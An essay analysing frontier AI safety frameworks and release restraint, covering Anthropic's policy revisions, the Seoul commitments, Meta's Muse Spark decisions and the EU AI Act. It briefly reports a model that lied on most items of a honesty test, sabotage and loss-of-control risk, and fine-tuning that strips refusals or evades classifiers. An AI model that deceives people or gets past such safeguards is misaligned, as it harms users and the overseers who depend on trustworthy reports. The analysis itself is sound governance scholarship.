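Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that ASL-3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but that one company alone might find higher levels impossible to reach. A report by the research institute RAND, which ranks defences against the theft of model weights from 1 to 5, had described level 5 as "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

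The thresholds had also been much harder to apply than Anthropic expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a working laboratory to help settle the question, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are already available.

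The main reason was a collective action problem. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research, and the total risk might go up. Williams and Freund report another reason: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

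| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model too dangerous for the available safeguards | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Theft of weights by hostile states | A duty for Anthropic at a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
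| Public account of risk | Capability and safeguards reports | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Higher safety levels, largely undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| A rival with better safeguards | No duty | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

The second row matters most for release restraint. The policy no longer contains the pause, but it still rules out an open release of a model above the chemical and biological threshold, whatever rivals do, because neither the classifiers nor the security around the weights would work once the weights were public. This costs Anthropic little at present, since it sells access to models it hosts.

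Anthropic dropped its more demanding commitments. It turned RAND's security level 4, which would protect model weights against state-level attackers, into a recommendation for the industry. It also replaced two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research with a single one. The lower of the old thresholds was a model able to do all the work of a junior remote researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified and mitigated the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. It removed the threshold two weeks later. By then, however, it had started to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without first finding that a model had reached the threshold.

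Four more versions followed by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could still pause even where the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, on 26 May, redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Previously it covered models that gave significant help to a moderately well-resourced team. Now a model has to be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which is probably a higher bar. However, the weapons now only have to be comparable to COVID-19, rather than far worse. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to give a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff. It was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on 2 December.

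### Was it a broken promise?

Critics complained that Anthropic had made the pause commitment look more binding than it was. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic broadened the clause in the second. Anthropic had therefore never strictly promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but Williams and Freund think it gave that impression and failed to correct it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, calls the move away from "implied" commitments to pause the biggest change in version 3. Others argue that the commitments were stronger than "implied" suggests.

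The critics have a good case. Anthropic could earn trust from the promise straight away, but would face its drawbacks only if it had to pause. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Anthropic never broke the promise, but dropped it before having to choose whether to keep it, so the promise never restrained anything.

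Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little marginal risk even if they added a lot. They prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose, of dropping the commitment openly, explaining why, and publishing more about its risks.

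They also worry that if Anthropic concludes in a Risk Report that the danger is unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway, people will not be alarmed the way they would be by a pause. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may weaken them without adding any transparency in return. Another concern is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. They argue that if the real difficulty is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

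They were less troubled than others by the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause, partly because they had already thought the company unlikely to keep it. That doubt counts against frameworks in general more than they seem to intend. If informed observers did not believe the promise while it was in force, it can't have done much to assure rivals that Anthropic would hold back.

The non-binding goals have a better record than their status might suggest. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers, almost three months early. The goal was to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Such work makes hosted models safer without slowing their release, so a company has good reason to do it.

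### Crossing a threshold under the new policy

Anthropic soon had occasion to apply the revised policy. Version 3.4 treats the threshold for automated AI research as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. To meet the second condition, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling.

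The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute as the year before and get three times as much out of each unit. Together these amount to a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the relevant section with access to a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that the private figures implied a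 factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the finding on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still evaluating the implications. It released Claude Mythos 5.2 at about the same time, with an assessment that this model did not appear to meet the threshold on its own.

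Under the policy, the finding commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its own AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. Any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such models now needs a full external review. The finding does not by itself commit the company to delay anything. The policy calls for a delay only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the danger. Under the first condition, the duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race, when a developer has the most to lose by holding back.

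The declaration still counts in the new policy's favour, because if Williams and Freund are right about the old incentives, Anthropic might have been slower to announce a finding that obliged it to stop. But outsiders cannot properly check the finding. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published review, though METR could say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's conclusions. According to Zinner, the material METR could not pass on included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November finding rests on.

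### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model that reaches the "High" threshold must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development too. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. At both companies, a dangerous finding delays a release only until the leaders accept that the safeguards are good enough.

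Rules of this form are stricter for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a developer can't count safeguards that users are able to remove. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to check whether someone else could push it up to the "High" threshold, and concluded that it fell short. Had it reached "High", OpenAI would have had to withhold the weights or find safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which nobody has managed reliably.

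### Meta's closed release

Meta is the most revealing case because it had built its reputation on publishing weights. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and the company could not mitigate the risk. If a model would significantly help bring about such a scenario without uniquely enabling it, Meta classed it as "high risk" and promised not to release it until the risk had been reduced to a moderate level. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* described this as a sign of a more cautious approach. Meta still published its most advanced weights that year without any public assessment against the framework.

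Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) introduced the second version of the framework in April, together with a safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. This replaces "uniquely enable" and is broader, since a model can contribute substantially to a plot that other tools would also support. Meta now promises to publish a report with every frontier release. The framework treats open release as one of several kinds of deployment, with no ban and no separate threshold. However, Meta has to update its report if it opens a model it previously kept closed.

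Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over time. Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark as the model behind its Meta AI assistant, but kept the weights private.

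That approval does not carry over to an open release. Users could strip those safeguards from downloaded weights, leaving roughly the model that Meta had rated "high risk". Under its own framework, Meta should not release a model with that rating, so the framework was a sufficient reason to withhold the weights.

Meta also had commercial reasons. *Life After Llama*, an article on the launch, notes that Meta was offering some businesses a private preview of paid access, which put it in competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. MediaPost reported that speculation about a turn away from open models had grown before the launch. If Meta had wanted to publish the model, it could have argued that the marginal risk was low. Its report compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the steps most likely to hold back someone making a weapon. The best of the three scored 56.3 on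 biological threats against Muse Spark's 50.0, and the two tied at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Muse Spark led on chemical threats, 66.7 to 53.3.

Events that summer make the commercial explanation look stronger. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), from July, again found "high risk" before safeguards, and Meta again released the model with safeguards. A month later, Meta promised to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) calls 1.2 Meta's most advanced model on the market. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, justified the plan as a way to compete with Chinese open models and prevent a few companies from controlling powerful AI.

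A promise to open 1.2 could be consistent with the framework if Meta had found safeguards that still work after people download the weights, or had removed the dangerous knowledge. Otherwise, it is hard to see why a more advanced model in the same family would be safer to publish than one that was "high risk" in July. The most likely explanation is that the framework and the business strategy both favoured a closed release in April, and the strategy changed in August. An assessment of 1.2 as an open model, including what it can do after hostile fine-tuning, would test this.

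### Has a framework ever stopped a release?

There is little public evidence that a framework has stopped a release outright. The clearest delay is OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss for extra tests of the kind its framework calls for, though a cautious company might have run them without a framework. The model came out within weeks. With ASL-3 and both Muse Spark models, the developer found a possible or actual danger, added safeguards and went ahead with release. Frameworks have so far influenced the conditions of release more than whether it happens.

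This record may understate the frameworks' effect. Developers usually publish their assessments when they release a model, so the public might never learn about a model that failed. Staff may also drop a risky plan early because they know it would not pass, as scientists may have done under the federal review of pathogen research. Meta's promise of a report with every release would not reveal a cancelled model. Anthropic's Risk Reports are more likely to reveal one, because they also cover some models the company uses only internally.

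## Did signatories keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments?

Most of the developers that have a safety framework had promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish one. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now called Z.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline for publishing a framework.

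The promise was easy for some signatories. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

### What the companies promised

The deadline for signatories was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also had to explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

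This last promise also applies to open-weight models, since publishing weights is one way to deploy a model. The promise has no competitor clause. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. But that permission covers how a company meets the commitments, and reading it as permission to drop one is a stretch.

The commitments set no common thresholds, so a company can keep its promise by choosing a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach. The company should take advice on the threshold from its home government, but only "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries and the EU separately agreed to work on identifying shared thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields.

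The commitments do not appoint a monitor or set a penalty for breaking them. Signatories must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to check their work, and they may keep commercially sensitive details from the public. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind can argue that it has nothing to assess.

### Who published a framework

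The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published grades for the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short on at least one component of the pledge. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR counted the signatories' frameworks but did not grade them. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In December, METR again named these six as having none. Of the other two, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness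 in China* (2025) reports eight failures, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are included.

Two of the six still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, found that Z.ai and Mistral had not published one. The other five signatories it covers had frameworks.

Z.ai is the most important of the companies that missed the deadline. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security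 partners had access in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model scored 54.4% on developing exploits in Z.ai's own tests, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

So a company can show some restraint without the document it promised. But Z.ai had set no threshold in advance, and outsiders could not tell what test result would have led it to keep the weights private for longer.

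### What the frameworks contained

Some signatories published frameworks that did not make all the promises the commitments required. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this measure, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had included the central promise in their frameworks.

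The Future of Life Institute says that four of those six (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have weakened or voided their pledges to pause on their own, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns on AI risk and grades severely, but Anthropic's policy itself clearly shows the change. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all expressed support for some form of pause. Their companies had promised in Seoul to stop whether or not anyone else did, but they now attached conditions, including that several leading companies in several countries, among them the United States and China, stop at the same time.

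Companies have also been accused of breaching frameworks that were still in force. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases found by the Midas Project. The clearest involves xAI, which published a draft full of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller framework six months late. The new version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably more dangerous when a model acts as an agent.

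In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, and acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Both companies were disputing how a rule applied. Such disputes need not damage a norm if somebody can settle them, but nobody could settle these, and the companies' own readings prevailed.

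### Do companies that publish weights comply less?

Frameworks are stricter for open-weight models, which gives developers of these models a reason not to write a framework. A rough test is to compare signatories that published the weights of their main language models in 2025 with those that didn't. Ten published them: 01.AI, Cohere, G42, IBM, Meta, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Four of these ten had a framework on METR's list, compared with eight of the other ten.

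The gap is large, but twenty companies are too few to prove much. If openness had nothing to do with compliance, a gap at least this wide in the same direction would appear by chance about one time in twelve. The gap also depends on which companies count as open. Google, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI have published the weights of some language models since the summit but kept their best ones closed, and counting these companies as open makes the gap disappear.

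| How the signatories are divided | Published a framework | Rest of the signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Main models are open-weight | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Any recent language model is open-weight | 9 of 15 | 3 of 5 |
| Founded or joined the Frontier Model Forum by 2024 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 14 |

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, is a better predictor of whether a signatory published a framework. All six companies that were members at the end of 2024 published one, including Meta, then the best-known advocate of open weights. These companies are also large or well funded, have policy staff, and had more contact with the governments that asked for the pledge. Nationality matters too, since none of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that open-weight developers break their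 promises, but it does show that several of the companies most likely to release advanced weights never set out what would stop them from doing so.

### How companies kept an earlier promise

The Seoul pledge followed a similar one in 2023, when companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for public evidence up to the end of 2024 and scored all sixteen signatories, which gave 480 judgements. Two researchers made each judgement independently and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

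The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the commitment closest to release restraint. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, though half of them got credit because they made no models that generate audio or images.

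These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security might have good reason to keep quiet about it, and most of the commitments did not require public reporting. The study also could not establish whether the companies would have acted the same way without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and allow public verification. The Seoul text partly met this recommendation. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by a given date, but the promise not to deploy a dangerous model remains very hard to check.

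### China's parallel commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds enough shared language to suggest that the drafters modeled the document on the Seoul text. Signatories promise to test their models for severe threats, disclose capabilities and limitations, and set up internal structures for safety. They also promise appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text does not specifically address.

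The Chinese text does not commit companies to defining an intolerable risk or saying what they would do if a model posed one, so a company can publish any model's weights without clearly violating it. Singer suggests the government was wary of restricting an industry it wanted to drive economic growth.

But the Chinese pledge may be more likely to become law. It came from an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and a think tank under the ministry announced it. An earlier pledge by the alliance and recommendations from its working groups formed the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Singer hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks. Two signed just before the summit, but neither had published a framework by the end of the year.

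### A failed promise or a first draft of the law?

If the pledge was meant to restrain releases, there is a strong case that it failed. Eight of twenty signatories did not deliver the framework they had promised, and six of the other twelve left out part of what it should contain. Several of the largest signatories have since weakened their promises to pause, or made them conditional. No signatory is publicly known to have abandoned a model because of the pledge.

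The pledge did better at spreading the practice of writing frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found in November that at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025. METR's list already had twelve in March, so at least seven seem to have appeared in the first three months or so of the year, a period that included the Paris deadline. Some of those companies might have acted anyway, because EU duties for general-purpose models were due to begin that August, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. The pressure seems to have faded afterward, since METR recorded no new publisher for the rest of the year.

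The frameworks then became a basis for binding rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice puts similar obligations on companies that sign it. Mistral, which never produced the framework it promised in Seoul, has signed that code. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the frameworks as a source and point of reference for legislation. It is less certain how much credit the Seoul commitments deserve, because Anthropic's policy was already eight months old when the summit met, and lawmakers could have copied it directly.

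The laws also inherited some of the pledge's weaknesses. Gallagher argues that they add legal consequences but still let companies write the standards and judge their own compliance. Dean Ball, a policy analyst she quotes, thinks this flexibility may be a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to choose the best standards. Both arguments have merit, but flexibility is much less useful for restraint if a company can loosen a threshold just before a model reaches it. The pledge is best regarded as having succeeded in getting companies to put commitments in writing but failed to hold them to the hardest one.

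### What did it cost to miss the deadline?

As far as outsiders can see, signatories that fell short have faced only low grades and criticism. Neither host government could impose a penalty, and the update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists new signatories but no removals. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Mistral came last and xAI also failed, but Anthropic kept the highest grade after dropping its promise to pause, and its framework scored slightly higher than OpenAI's.

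Governments have kept inviting the same companies to make new promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI signed a joint commitment in September 2026 alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. In November, Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, whose signatories promise ways to shut models down. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks effective enforcement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several leading developers signed ten principles in December, drafted after a meeting with King Charles.

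Of these newer pledges, the White House commitment comes closest to fixing a fault in the Seoul text, because it calls for independent audits. An auditor could report that a company had broken its framework, but would have much less to report if the company had rewritten the framework first.

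## What can the EU AI Act stop a developer from releasing?

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework or abandon a pledge, but it must follow the EU AI Act as long as it offers models in Europe. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. The European Commission enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine developers and request that they restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need anyone's approval to release a frontier model, and the Commission can use its powers more easily after a release than before one.

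### Which models the strictest duties cover

A model above the threshold of 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The underlying test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their compute before they start training, so the notice should usually arrive months before a release. In it, the developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, and end if the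 Commission accepts the developer's argument.

This right to argue could become more important over time. The threshold is fixed, but "the most advanced models" keep improving, so a developer whose model is a year behind the frontier could have a reasonable case for leaving the category, even though the model might still be able to help someone make a weapon. In effect, the definition lets developers argue from marginal risk, which they couldn't do if it depended only on what a model can do.

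artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four additional duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
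- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Publishing the weights does not excuse a developer from any of these, because the Act's open-source exemption stops short of models with systemic risk.

### Does the Act ever forbid a release in advance?

The EU AI Act does not expressly stop developers from releasing general-purpose models. A developer that has notified the Commission of a new model can publish the weights without waiting for a reply. Under EU merger law, by contrast, companies generally can't complete a large merger until the Commission has cleared it.

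According to the European Commission (2026), the Act requires developers to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before putting them on the EU market. This constrains when they can release a model, but the Act doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A developer arguably breaches its duty to mitigate if it publishes a model whose dangers it has barely reduced. I expect that argument would succeed in an extreme case, but a court would have to decide afterwards how much risk was too much.

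Other parts of the Act do set barriers before release, but for AI systems, meaning the products that companies build on models. Some high-risk systems need certification from an outside body before they go on sale. The Act also bans certain systems outright, and in 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added another ban. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the new ban. Since 2 December 2026, a company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification, unless they have reasonable safeguards.

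This ban applies to openly licensed systems too. According to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which mentions open-source releases, what a company must do when users get around its safeguards depends partly on how it released the system. The EU has therefore written a release ban that depends on the quality of safeguards, but only for one narrow kind of harm. It has no equivalent for a model that helps people make biological weapons. The ban also may not cover a model whose safeguards can be removed only by substantial fine-tuning, since the fine-tuning could count as significant technical modification.

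### What the Commission can ask for

The Commission can request documents and information from a developer. If these leave it unsure whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. It can ask for access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request mitigation if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Officials can talk to the developer before making a request, and if the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

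The clause on ordinary compliance covers the duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as documentation, but omits the four extra duties in Article 55. For a dangerous model, the Commission would therefore have to use either the mitigation clause, which requires an evaluation first, or the clause on restriction and recall, which requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* supports a broad reading of these powers, since it treats both mitigation and recall as ways to enforce developers' obligations.

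The Act does not explicitly limit restrictions to models that are already public, so the Commission could try to block a planned release. That would be the closest the Act comes to allowing an advance ban. The Commission would need to know about the danger before the release, and the developer could argue that the Act does not apply to a model until it is released.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

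The Act leaves most of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

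A company that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework, much like those developers had already published voluntarily, and gives it to the AI Office. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks, which must include four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It analyses each risk through tests, expert judgement and modelling of how harm might occur, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be.

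Next, the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must judge them against criteria set in advance, normally tiers of dangerous capability, and leave a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. The wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu commits signatories to deciding "whether or not to proceed" with development, release or use based on this judgement. The detailed measure beneath it is stricter and allows a company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the company must first reduce them, and where necessary keep the model off the market, restrict it, or withdraw or recall it.

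The mitigations have to be robust against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company plans to release the model. The chapter is therefore stricter for open weights, as developers' own frameworks are. The company also has to protect the weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them, and it gives the AI Office a report of its assessment and its reasons for proceeding.

On paper, the Code contains the promise to stop that Anthropic removed from its own policy, and it has no general exception for a company whose rivals continue. But each company still chooses and applies its own criteria. The main outside check before release is evaluation by independent experts. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets a company skip this if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The AI Office has been consulting experts on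 what should count as qualified.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission's (2025) initial list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list included no major Chinese developer. Apart from Mistral, then, the companies best known for publishing the weights of their most advanced models had not signed.

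A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information.

Signing the Code matters most if the risk turns out to be unacceptable, because a signatory has promised in writing not to proceed. A company that has not signed can argue that it met the duty to mitigate in some other way, and the Commission would have to prove otherwise. However, the Code is voluntary, so breaking it is not a separate offence. A signatory that breaks it loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but the Commission still has to prove that it breached the Act.

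### An open-weight model, from notification to release

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens and then publish it:

6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The developer settles the plan on 1 March, so it knows then that the model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it has signed the Code and notifies on the last possible day, its framework is due by 12 April, before training ends in July.

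In August, the developer's staff fine-tune a copy to remove the refusals and find that the model gives significant help to someone trying to make a known biological weapon. This risk is above the tier the framework accepts. The developer could offer the model only as a hosted service with filters, or remove the dangerous material from the training data and train again, at great expense. It can't honestly conclude that the refusals make an open release safe, because its own staff have just removed them.

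If the developer hasn't signed, it faces the same facts but has made no explicit promise to stop. It might point out that a rival's open model gives similar help and that its own adds little risk, then publish in September.

By then the Commission has known about the model for six months, but it may not know about the danger, because the notification only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The AI Office would normally get the results of the August tests in the developer's report, which even a signatory does not have to provide until release. The Code also lets a signatory deliver the full report up to fifteen working days after release if it has already provided an interim version. This is sensible for a hosted model, but if the weights are open, thousands of people may have downloaded them before officials read the complete safety case.

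The AI Office could ask for the test results in August, and a well-staffed regulator that knew an open release was coming probably would. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is a respectable number, but those staff have to cover every frontier developer.

### What could recall mean for published weights?

The Act defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system means trying to get it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled. Withdrawing it means trying to keep it from reaching more users through the supply chain. If the same meanings apply to models, the developer in the example could comply with a withdrawal fairly easily by deleting its own download page and asking sites such as Hugging Face to remove other copies.

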